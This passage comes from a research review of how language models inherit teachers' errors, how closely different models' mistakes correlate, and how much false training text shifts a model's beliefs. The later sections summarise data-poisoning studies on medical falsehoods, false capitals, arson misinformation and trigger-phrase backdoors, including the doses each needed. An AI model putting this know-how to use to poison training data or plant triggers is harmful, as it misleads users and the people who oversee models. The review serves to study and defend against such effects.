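| At random | 54.9 |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 54.8 |
| From three digits | 48.8 |
| From two digits | 49.2 |
| From one digit | 43.4 |
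| One coherent rule for all problems of a type | 49.9 |

The ranking of random, coherent and one-digit errors stayed the same in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the shares were 56.6, 49.3 and 43.7 percent. A fixed rule that the model couldn't learn had the same effect as a random choice. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends on the student, and a more capable student might learn a pattern in its teacher's mistakes that a weaker one would miss. No larger model in these experiments learned the hardest pattern, so this remains untested.

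The 43.4 percent is weak evidence that the model preferred falsehoods. Compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern predicts, the correct answer still had 65.1 percent of the probability. Its overall share fell below 50 percent because the model also gave some probability to the other possible wrong answers. The corpora also contained different problems, and the models trained on the one-digit pattern may have been less sure of the correct answer. The saved results can't distinguish this from a shift towards the false pattern.

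### Changed names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tried a version of the experiment on real text from Wikipedia, with false names, dates and other details in half the paragraphs. Under random substitution, the program chose each replacement independently, so the same city could become a different one each time. Under coherent substitution, it used a fixed list that always replaced a given city with the same other city.

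| Model size (parameters) | Random substitution: correct paragraph preferred (%) | Coherent substitution: correct paragraph preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 69.5 | 48.7 |
| 12 million | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| 26 million | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 71.4 | 45.9 |

With random substitution, a typical paragraph had eight places where a name or detail could change, and so a great many possible false versions. In a pairwise test, even a model with no preference for real names should have chosen the correct paragraph nearly every time. Krestnikov therefore draws no conclusion from the figures of about 70 percent for random substitution. The results for coherent substitution are easier to interpret, because each paragraph had only one false version. They give no sign that the models filtered out consistently wrong names.

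Another test used paragraphs with only one name to replace, so that Krestnikov could list all the alternatives, about 2,800 per paragraph. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name at most 5.6 percent of the total, so the measure is useless for random substitution. For coherent substitution, the correct name received 52.4 percent on average, close to the 50 percent expected without a preference. However, each run had only 25 such paragraphs, and models trained on unaltered text scored only about 70 percent on them, so the test could easily have missed a small preference.

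### Structured noise in image labels

An older experiment on images, in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023), also compares random with patterned errors. It used *self-distillation*, in which teacher and student have the same design. The teacher learned to classify photographs from labels, some of which were wrong, and the student then learned only from the teacher's predictions (soft labels) for the same photographs. For both models, the researchers trained only the last layer of an existing image network.

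They corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise could replace the right label with any other. Hierarchical noise replaced it with a similar category, so a shark might be labeled a trout or a ray. Adversarial noise replaced it with one of the five categories that a teacher trained on correct labels found hardest to distinguish from the right one. The table shows accuracy when half the labels were wrong.

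| Dataset and noise | Teacher (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random | 57.6 | 66.2 |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | 48.7 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100, hierarchical | 50.8 | 55.0 |
| Food-101, random | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Food-101, adversarial | 48.9 | 50.8 |

Students outperformed their teachers under every kind of label noise but did slightly worse than them when all the labels were correct. Compared with random noise, patterned noise reduced students' gains over their teachers on Caltech-256 but increased them on CIFAR-100 and Food-101, so these results don't support a simple rule that students correct only random errors. On all three datasets, though, students were 5 to 12 points less accurate with patterned noise than with random noise.

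The patterned noise was also milder than the recurring error in the 62-to-70-percent example. Hierarchical noise split the wrong half of the labels evenly among four similar categories, so each got 12.5 percent and the right label kept 50 percent. Adversarial noise gave each of the five wrong categories 10 percent. The right label was always the most common one, so a student could still learn it. Das and Sanghavi did not test a case in which most sharks were labelled as trout.

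Their theory shows how learning from a teacher can remove random errors even when there are only two possible labels. A teacher that trains on a wrong label gives it less than full confidence, because similar examples have correct labels. The student trains on the teacher's less confident prediction, and the similar examples move the student's own prediction further towards the right answer. In one of their settings, with 40 percent of labels flipped at random, the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student 100 percent. The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfectly separable classes and equal similarity between all examples in a class. With too many flipped labels, the student does no better than the teacher.

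For linear regression, they also prove that relying more on the teacher's predictions reduces the student's error from random noise but increases the error that would remain after averaging over the noise. They assume that the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the input. A systematic error breaks that assumption. If the labels for one kind of input are always too high, averaging won't bring them down, and the student will learn the raised values as though they were correct.

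### From constructed errors to real teachers

Krestnikov makes no claims about the models that companies deploy, which are far larger. In the experiments, design mattered as well as size. Against random errors, a 418-million-parameter model based on Qwen3 gave the correct answer 56.8 percent of the time, but an older GPT-2 design of almost the same size did so 51.2 percent of the time, too close to the baseline to establish an effect. The contrast between random and coherent errors may well hold in larger models, but there is no reason to expect a preference of exactly nine points.

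A more important difference is that these models had no training before they were given the false rules. A student built on a pretrained model has already been trained on many examples of ordinary algebra, and a few thousand solutions using a(b + c) = ab + c would conflict with that training. Another of Krestnikov's experiments hints at how much such conflicts matter. Adding steps that checked the coherent false solutions against another kind of mathematics raised the smallest models' preference for the correct solution from 47.2 to 70.9 percent. That figure comes from a pairwise test, without the fuller measure, so the true effect is probably smaller.

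Real errors also fall between purely random and purely systematic. A teacher might give one wrong year for Marrant more often than any other, and which year that is could depend on how the question is worded. Zhao's parsing results suggest that a real teacher's mistakes can be random enough for a student to improve on them. But in the weak-to-strong experiments, students often became less accurate as training continued, which suggests that some of their teachers' errors were systematic enough to learn. Neither study directly separated random from systematic errors.

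The mathematical experiments may also overstate how well students correct errors about arbitrary facts. Correct mathematical solutions follow rules that random errors don't, so a student has a reason to prefer them beyond how often they appear. Marrant's birth year follows no rule, so a student has no comparable reason to prefer 1947 to a random alternative. False answers may even be easier to learn if they follow a rule. If a teacher calculates birth years by subtracting 25 from the year of each person's first publication, a student can learn that rule instead of thousands of separate years, and can then apply it to people the teacher never mentioned.

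Context might help a student with some systematic errors. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model learned to represent true and false statements differently because the distinction helped it predict what came next. On the web, a page with one absurd claim often contains others, and a student could use these as a sign that the rest of the page is unreliable, but it would have no such sign if a teacher got Marrant's birth year wrong in an otherwise accurate biography.

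## Whether different models make the same mistakes

If a teacher keeps giving the same wrong answer, asking it again won't help. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people put difficult science questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. In 77 percent of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases.

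A developer might therefore pool the answers of several teachers, but this helps only if the teachers make different mistakes. The simulated experts in Abreu and colleagues' work made different mistakes, but the mistakes of real models overlap.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two models can fail on the same questions, and they can also give the same wrong answers. The second is worse for a student, because two teachers who give Ilse Marrant's birth year as 1952 and 1939 don't add up to a majority for either year. Researchers measure it with

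$$\text{agreement when both are wrong} = \frac{\text{questions on which both give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that both get wrong}}.$$

Leaving out correct answers matters because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on at least 81 percent of questions just by being right. On a question with $k$ options, two models that choose at random among the $k-1$ wrong ones will match with probability $1/(k-1)$, which is one in three for four options and one in nine for ten.

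Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, applied this baseline to 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions, many with ten options. Every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, by 13 standard deviations for the median pair. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer to each of these questions. The actual share varied fairly evenly across the questions, from 23 to 100 percent.

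Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the records of two public leaderboards to compare many more models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance (%) | Average agreement when both are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3 | 60 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7 | 42.3 |

Twenty models also rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. Their ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways. The correlation between these differences was about 0.65 for pairs of models of average accuracy from different companies.

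On HELM, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong, which makes sense because one appears to be a version of the other that can also process images. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87 percent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models made more similar errors. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The predicted figure was 74 percent if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8. A developer who picks the most accurate teachers will get fewer errors, but the remaining errors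 will be harder to remove by pooling the teachers' answers.

Models can also make similar errors when they aren't choosing from a list of options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for members of human crowds. The models might have read about some outcomes in training, but the average correlation was almost unchanged when Spiro excluded the questions on which all three were confidently right.

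These correlations are less striking than they look, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. The human range also comes from other research, not from these 568 questions. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

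### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models also agree about things they could not have read about. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". Other models then answered without seeing which option was marked. Random guessing among the four options would match the marked answer 25 percent of the time, but the models matched it 54 percent of the time. When the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, the other models matched its answer 86 percent of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

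Zhou and colleagues looked for simple explanations for the models' high scores. The marked option was often the longest, but always choosing the longest would not have produced scores that high. They shuffled the options, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain them either. Three AI researchers who tried to guess the answers did much worse than the models.

Models that write code sometimes call for software packages that don't exist. Later studies tested whether different models independently invent the same ones, which is harder than recognizing another model's invention. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) took pairs of recent models and divided the number of made-up names that both produced by the number that either produced. The average was 0.22. For two lists of equal length, this means about 36 percent of the names on each list are also on the other. *When LLMs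 Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which covers the programming language Rust, found that 55 percent of invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of other inventions.

Two models can arrive at the same package name separately because the name is partly predictable from what the package is supposed to do, but Marrant's birth year can't be predicted in this way. *HalluScore* (2026) tested factual questions, but its measure of overlap covers only whether two models hallucinated on the same questions, not whether they gave the same wrong answer. This overlap was 62 to 70 percent for pairs within the Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families and often below 35 percent between GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5 also hallucinates less, which would probably lower its overlap even if all the models' errors were independent.

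### How much a correlated teacher adds

The cost of correlation is easiest to see as a number of effective votes. Suppose that $n$ teachers answer the same questions. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two teachers' scores. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the $n$ scores has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

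With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent teachers, it would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Five teachers with a correlation of $r = 0.75$ therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.75), or 1.25 independent teachers. Adding more teachers hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent teachers cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.33 here.

Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose five teachers are each right on 60 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. Now suppose that on a random three-quarters of the questions, all five give the same answer, which is right 60 percent of the time, and that they answer the rest independently. The correlation between any two teachers' errors is then 0.75, and the majority is right only 62 percent of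 the time.

Kim and colleagues' agreement rates can't be used as $r$ because they don't measure how often models fail on the same questions. The formula doesn't account for which wrong answers the teachers give. Five teachers who give five different wrong birth years for Marrant count as highly correlated, even though they don't make a student more likely to learn any one of those years in particular.

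*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $r$ for nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same error patterns would have reached 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

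Pooling models can still improve accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judges was more accurate than any of its members, even though it counted as about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Using teachers from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different errors. Both studies used models as judges, so their results apply more directly to a checker that shares its teacher's errors than to the teachers themselves.

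### Shared sources or hard questions?

If several models give 1952 as Marrant's birth year, they may all have learned it from the same web page. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on the history of writing and found that they made very similar errors about the features of 300 scripts. It likewise attributes the similarity to web text, on the grounds that the models have essentially nothing else in common. But the models also answered the same questions, and large language models tend to have similar designs and similar later stages of training.

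Shared data can make errors more alike. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), decision systems that shared training data were more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. Spiro offers some evidence that models learn biases from human writing. The three models tended to be most biased on the same subjects as human forecasters before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five subject areas.

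Zhou and colleagues also suspect that pretraining is the cause. Two small recent models could guess the marked answers after pretraining alone, whereas most models from before ChatGPT scored close to chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. However, the older models may simply have been poor at multiple-choice tests.

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated how often models should agree if the chance of a correct response depended only on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

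$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is correct on item } i)=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, $a_i$ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Without $d_i$, the models were strongly correlated. Including it removed most of the excess correlation, and for some pairs the excess became slightly negative.

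This doesn't rule out shared sources, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If a false web page misled every model, the formula would treat the question as hard. Jo and colleagues showed the problem with OpenAI's models, which looked uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated when other companies' models were included. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a popular wrong option counts as difficult whatever made it popular. They proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, and conclude that they can't yet tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

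Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty from how much people disagreed about each item. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models, and across all three datasets it explained at most about a third. However, this measure would miss any questions that are easy for people but hard for language models.

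### Faulty answer keys and tempting options

A mistake in the answer key can explain why models choose the same "wrong" option, while difficulty alone does not. Bradley examined the seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 of 100 four-option questions, and every model gives the truly correct answer to those three. On the other questions, models choose wrong options at random, so when two models miss the same question, they give the same answer a third of the time. Two weak models that miss the same 27 of the other questions will agree on 12 of 30 apparent errors, or 40 percent. Two strong models that miss the same 3 will agree on 4 of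 6, or 67 percent. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found, but Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and it isn't clear how many the leaderboard data contains.

A valid question can have one especially tempting wrong option. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) found that the wrong options a model chooses are enough to estimate its ability well. Models of similar ability may therefore choose the same wrong options without having learned them from the same text. Bradley also found a question for which GPT-4o strongly preferred the same wrong option whether or not it could see the question.

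If people and models favour the same wrong option, the option itself may be tempting. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models picked out the wrong answer people chose most often on 54 percent of reading questions, compared with 35 percent expected by chance. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models playing the part of maths students did so on 31 to 47 percent of questions, only modestly above chance. Tempting options probably explain some of the agreement between models, but the overlap with people could also arise because models learned common human mistakes from their training text.

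### Similar training, copying and letter preferences

Companies use similar post-training methods, which might push different models towards the same answers. Ding suggests that post-training may have made GPT-4.1 repeat itself without becoming more accurate, but did not test this. Post-training can't be the only cause of agreement between models, because Zhou and colleagues found agreement in models that had only been pretrained.

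One model may also have trained on another's answers. If one teacher learned the wrong answer 1952 from another, their two votes come from a single mistake. Distillation could explain some of the similarity between companies' models, but probably not the 99.87 percent agreement between text-unicorn and Palmyra, because distilled students usually differ more from their teachers. The leaderboard may instead have recorded the same model under two names, or recorded its answers wrongly.

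Some agreement between models comes from the format of the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving each option to a different letter each time. Models tended to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill explained. The largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer and had little to do with the question's subject. It depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time when the options were in their original order.

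Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it disappeared when Ali kept one model from each group of closely related models. Ali linked the pattern mainly to two pairs of nearly identical models, such as the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but did not test whether those pairs failed together because of shared training data.

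Ali studied which questions models fail on, not which wrong options they choose. But two models that tend to guess "A" will often choose the same wrong option, so letter preferences could also inflate Kim and colleagues' figures. Letter preferences can't explain all the evidence, though, because reversing the order of the labels barely changed Kohli's result, and invented package names don't involve answer letters.

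### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared false source | Train models from scratch with and without the source | The shared error appears only in models trained with it |
| Hard questions | Measure difficulty without using the models' own answers | Agreement falls to the chance level among equally hard questions |
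| A faulty answer key | Have experts recheck the answers | The shared "error" turns out to be correct |
| A tempting option | Ask the question without listing options | Models stop giving the same wrong answer |
| Similar later training | Compare each model before and after that training | Agreement rises afterwards |
| Distillation | Train copies of the student with and without the teacher's text | Only the copy trained on that text shares the teacher's errors |
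| Letter preference | Move the options to different letters | Models keep choosing the same letter |

The clearest test of whether shared sources cause models to make the same mistakes would use invented people, as Abreu and colleagues did. Researchers could write two collections of text that differ only in the false birth years they contain, then train models of several designs on each. If shared text causes the errors, models trained on the same collection should give the same false years, whatever their design. Outside researchers can't run this test on most commercial models because they can't see the training data or retrain the models without it.

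Even without knowing why possible teachers make the same mistakes, a developer can measure how correlated their errors are on questions with known answers. But the cause affects what the developer should do next. If two teachers both learned the wrong answer "1952" from a false web page, deleting the page would help. If one learned it from the other, it would be better to replace one of them.

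## How much false text it takes to change what a model believes

When several teachers share a mistake, a student's training text may repeat the same wrong birth year many times. Whether the student learns that year depends partly on the *dose*, meaning how often the false claim appears in training. Researchers measure the dose as a share of all the training text, a share of the text on one topic, or a number of repetitions. The same dose can look tiny by one measure and very large by another.

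### One claim, three doses

Suppose a student trains on a trillion tokens of text. Ten passages correctly state that Ilse Marrant was born in 1947, but 30 more, written by a teacher, give 1952. The text also includes 30 passages that name the wrong capital of France and a million that name Paris. Each of these passages is 100 tokens long.

| Measure of dose | Marrant's birth year | Capital of France |
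|---|---|---|
| Number of false passages | 30 | 30 |
| Share of all training text (%) | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Share of the passages on that fact (%) | 75 | 0.003 |

A student that simply matched these frequencies would give 1952 a probability of 75 percent and would almost never name the wrong capital. In general, with $f$ false passages and $t$ true ones of $\ell$ tokens each, in a corpus of $N$ tokens,

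$$\text{share of all text}=\frac{f\ell}{N},\qquad \text{share of the text on the topic}=\frac{f}{f+t}.$$

Adding text about other subjects shrinks the false text's share of the whole corpus but not its share of the text about Marrant. A tiny share of a large corpus can also repeat a false claim many times. Here, 0.001 percent of the training text would be 10 million tokens, enough for 100,000 passages about Marrant.

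### Medical falsehoods at one part in 100,000

Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that even a small amount of false medical text in training can produce a harmful model, according to the US health agency AHRQ's summary of the study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (PSNet, 2025). The researchers added false medical text, written by a language model, to the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation without Triggers* (2026), they measured harm through blinded clinical review, in which reviewers judge passages without knowing which model wrote them.

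NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the research team work, reports that the risk of medical harm was significantly greater when false text made up 0.001 percent of the training data. According to TechSpot, over 7 percent of the model's answers at this level contained incorrect information. Some of those errors would presumably have occurred anyway, since models trained on unaltered data also make medical mistakes. The study did not find a level low enough to be harmless, according to Ars Technica, as quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*.

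The 0.001 percent is a share of all the training text. Because the false text was concentrated on chosen medical topics, it must have made up a much larger share of the training text about those topics. The result therefore doesn't mean that one false sentence in 100,000 is enough to change a model's answer regardless of the subject.

The altered models scored about as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks. An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu suggests how a benchmark can miss such a change. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model preferred the false location on all 12 direct probes. But only two of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a broad test, are explicitly about the spleen's location, and the model answered both correctly. It scored 69.3 percent overall, compared with 69.6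 percent for a model trained on matching documents with the correct location. Both scores were about 8 points below the original model's, so nearly all of the decline came from the additional training itself rather than from the false location.

Tian and Rizoiu also cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of documents needed to implant a behaviour set off by a trigger phrase stayed nearly constant across the corpus sizes tested. Implanting a false belief about a well-known fact differs because the belief has to displace many true statements, while a rare trigger phrase has little other text to compete with.

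### Mixing false statements with true ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied how the share of false texts on a topic affects what a model believes. They further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 facts. The texts imitated news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other genres. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. The researchers varied how many texts gave the false alternative, then asked the models questions in several formats.

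| False share of the training texts (%) | Answers that gave the false alternative (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5–9 |
| 50 | 27–33 |
| 90 or 100 | more than 55, up to about 64 |

The remaining answers were correct or ambiguous, and ambiguous ones typically made up 25 to 35 percent of all answers. If 30 percent were ambiguous, the false alternative would account for about 10 percent of the clear answers at the lowest dose and 43 percent at the middle one. The models' answers therefore roughly matched the proportions in their training text. At the middle dose, earlier training may have left the models with a slight preference for the truth.

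The models' answers stayed stable for long periods of training, then shifted suddenly towards the false alternative. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per fact. This is a small amount of text, but the models were not training on any other subject at the time.

Churina and colleagues found that preferences about concrete, common facts moved furthest, while those about specialized or date-specific facts were more stable. This fits the loss formula, which pushes a true answer down harder the higher its initial probability. In ordinary training, though, common facts also appear in many more true statements, which push their probability back up. The experiment removed that protection by setting the ratio of true to false statements.

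Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capital cities let us compare all three measures. For each of 11 countries, two small Qwen models were given 465 statements naming the true capital and either 500 or 1,000 naming a false one.

| False statements per country | Share of statements about that capital (%) | Share of all training tokens (%) | Direct probes favouring the false capital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
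| 500 | 52 | about 21 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 | 68 | about 35 | 100 |

In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, the false capital got the higher probability in every probe when it appeared in about two-thirds of the statements. Churina and colleagues' models gave false answers only about 60 percent of the time, even when given only false text. Much of this difference probably comes from the tests. Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of two named cities after a short phrase, so every probe had to favour one or the other. Churina and colleagues classified written answers and counted badly formatted or vague ones as ambiguous.

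A small amount of false text can also change a model in ways its answers don't show. In a separate experiment with 999 false statements spread across the countries, neither model wrote a false capital for any of 55 prompts. But both assigned a probability of about 13 percent to the first token of the false answer, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on true statements.

### From answers to decisions

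Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital to test whether a model's answer predicts how it uses a fact. A board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one from training. A program with access to the board asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, then picks the city that best fits the answers. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change the choice if the other six are right. The program follows a fixed rule, so any change in its choices must come from a change in the model's answers.

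Eight models were trained on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements per country. Matched copies were trained on true statements in the same positions. The table gives four of the eight results.

| Model | Direct probes favouring the false capital (%) | False city chosen in the game, after true / false training (%) | True city chosen in the game, after true / false training (%) |
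|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |

All eight models favoured the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct probes. But in the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true text. Poor skill at the game can't explain this difference, because the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model still found the true capital on 96 percent of boards.

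The program's tolerance for wrong answers explains part of the gap, but much of it appears earlier. When the smallest model had to choose directly from eight cities, it chose the false capital 94.5 percent of the time. When it answered a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the true capital from the false one, its answer matched the false capital only 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent after training on true statements. In the experiments with the small Qwen models, the training statements followed only five sentence patterns, and the direct probes were also short phrases to complete. The models may have learned what comes after "The capital of France is" without changing how they used the fact in other tasks.

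Answers to questions that refer to a capital without naming it support this explanation. Three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on false capitals, answered 231 questions such as which currency the capital of Chile uses. They gave a detail belonging to the false city once when asked for the answer alone, and 63 times when told to name the capital first. One copy answered "Chilean peso" in the first format but wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro" in the second. A model that writes out its reasoning may therefore be more likely to act on a falsehood than one that answers immediately, although a direct answer about Chile's currency doesn't require knowing its capital.

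The game also revealed changes that the direct probes missed. At a dose of 500, the smallest model still favoured the true capital on the direct probes in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true city to the false one. The corresponding number for two models trained only on true statements was about 3. A probe that records only which city the model favours does not show how strongly it favours it. In those 15 cases, the average lead of the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which made it about 1.16 times as probable per token as the false one.

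Training on false text also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the false claim. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points. Many of the smallest Qwen model's additional mistakes were also choices of a third city. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, a third city may best fit all seven answers.

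### The arson story

The capital experiments used one short claim at a high dose. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but both the number and the accusation were wrong. According to a police statement, officers had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

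The 100 passages with the false claim made up 1.76 percent of the 256,000 tokens in the training text. For comparison, other copies of the model trained on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Three copies in each group then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson, out of 36 |
|---|---|
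| False posts | 15 |
| Corrected posts | 3 |
| Neutral text | 1 |

Of the 15 false answers, 13 came from prompts that didn't mention arson. The three copies gave 2, 5 and 8 false answers out of 12, and the base model never made the claim. In a single run with 25 false passages, or 0.44 percent of the tokens, the model made the claim in 6 of 12 answers, while the copy from the same run with 100 passages made it in 5. This suggests that 100 passages may have been more than necessary, though one run isn't enough to show that the dose doesn't matter. The extra training contained little else about these police figures, so the false passages made up a much larger share of the text on that topic than of the text as a whole.

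Only seven of the 15 false answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for the original number would have missed more than half of them. To test the number and the accusation separately, the researchers wrote new passages that changed one at a time. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to that claim in 58 percent of answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 67 percent when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the legal action correctly never led to the arson claim, although 42 percent of the answers repeated the number. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers.

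Later in training, the model also gave the exact false number, 183, less often, but its replies were still too high. The researchers asked how many people police had charged, then used a fixed rule to decide whether the reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number is 24, so the correct decision was no in both cases. Between an early and a late point in training, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, mostly because they changed to 133, while wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts did not cause all of these mistakes, since models trained on neutral text made 68 and those trained on corrected posts made 48.

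### What correction restores

More training might remove a false claim that a student has learned. Tian and Rizoiu first tried training models that had learned a false capital on true text about other countries, but this did not help. In one Qwen experiment, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the correct capitals restored the answers. The damage was clearest in the experiment where false statements had completely replaced true ones during the earlier training. After correction, those models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons but won only 10.8 percent of games, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from choosing one of eight cities at random. Models that had always trained on true statements still won 88.4 percent after the same additional training.

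Before the correction, the models had won 81 to 94 percent of games. Afterward, they lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions, and answered "true" to about half of them whether or not that was correct. There is little sign that they still believed in the false capitals, since they chose the false city on only 25 of 825 boards. The false training and the correction had together damaged a skill that the game needed, and a direct probe of the capitals could not detect the damage.

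In ordinary training text, a false statement is more likely to appear alongside true ones than to replace them all. Tian and Rizoiu also tested this case and found much less damage. Correction brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8 percent and lowered accuracy in the game from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. The results were sometimes better and sometimes worse than those of models that had read only true statements. However, the corrected models still had a weaker preference for the truth. When told to play as if the false city were the capital, they chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for models without the false training.

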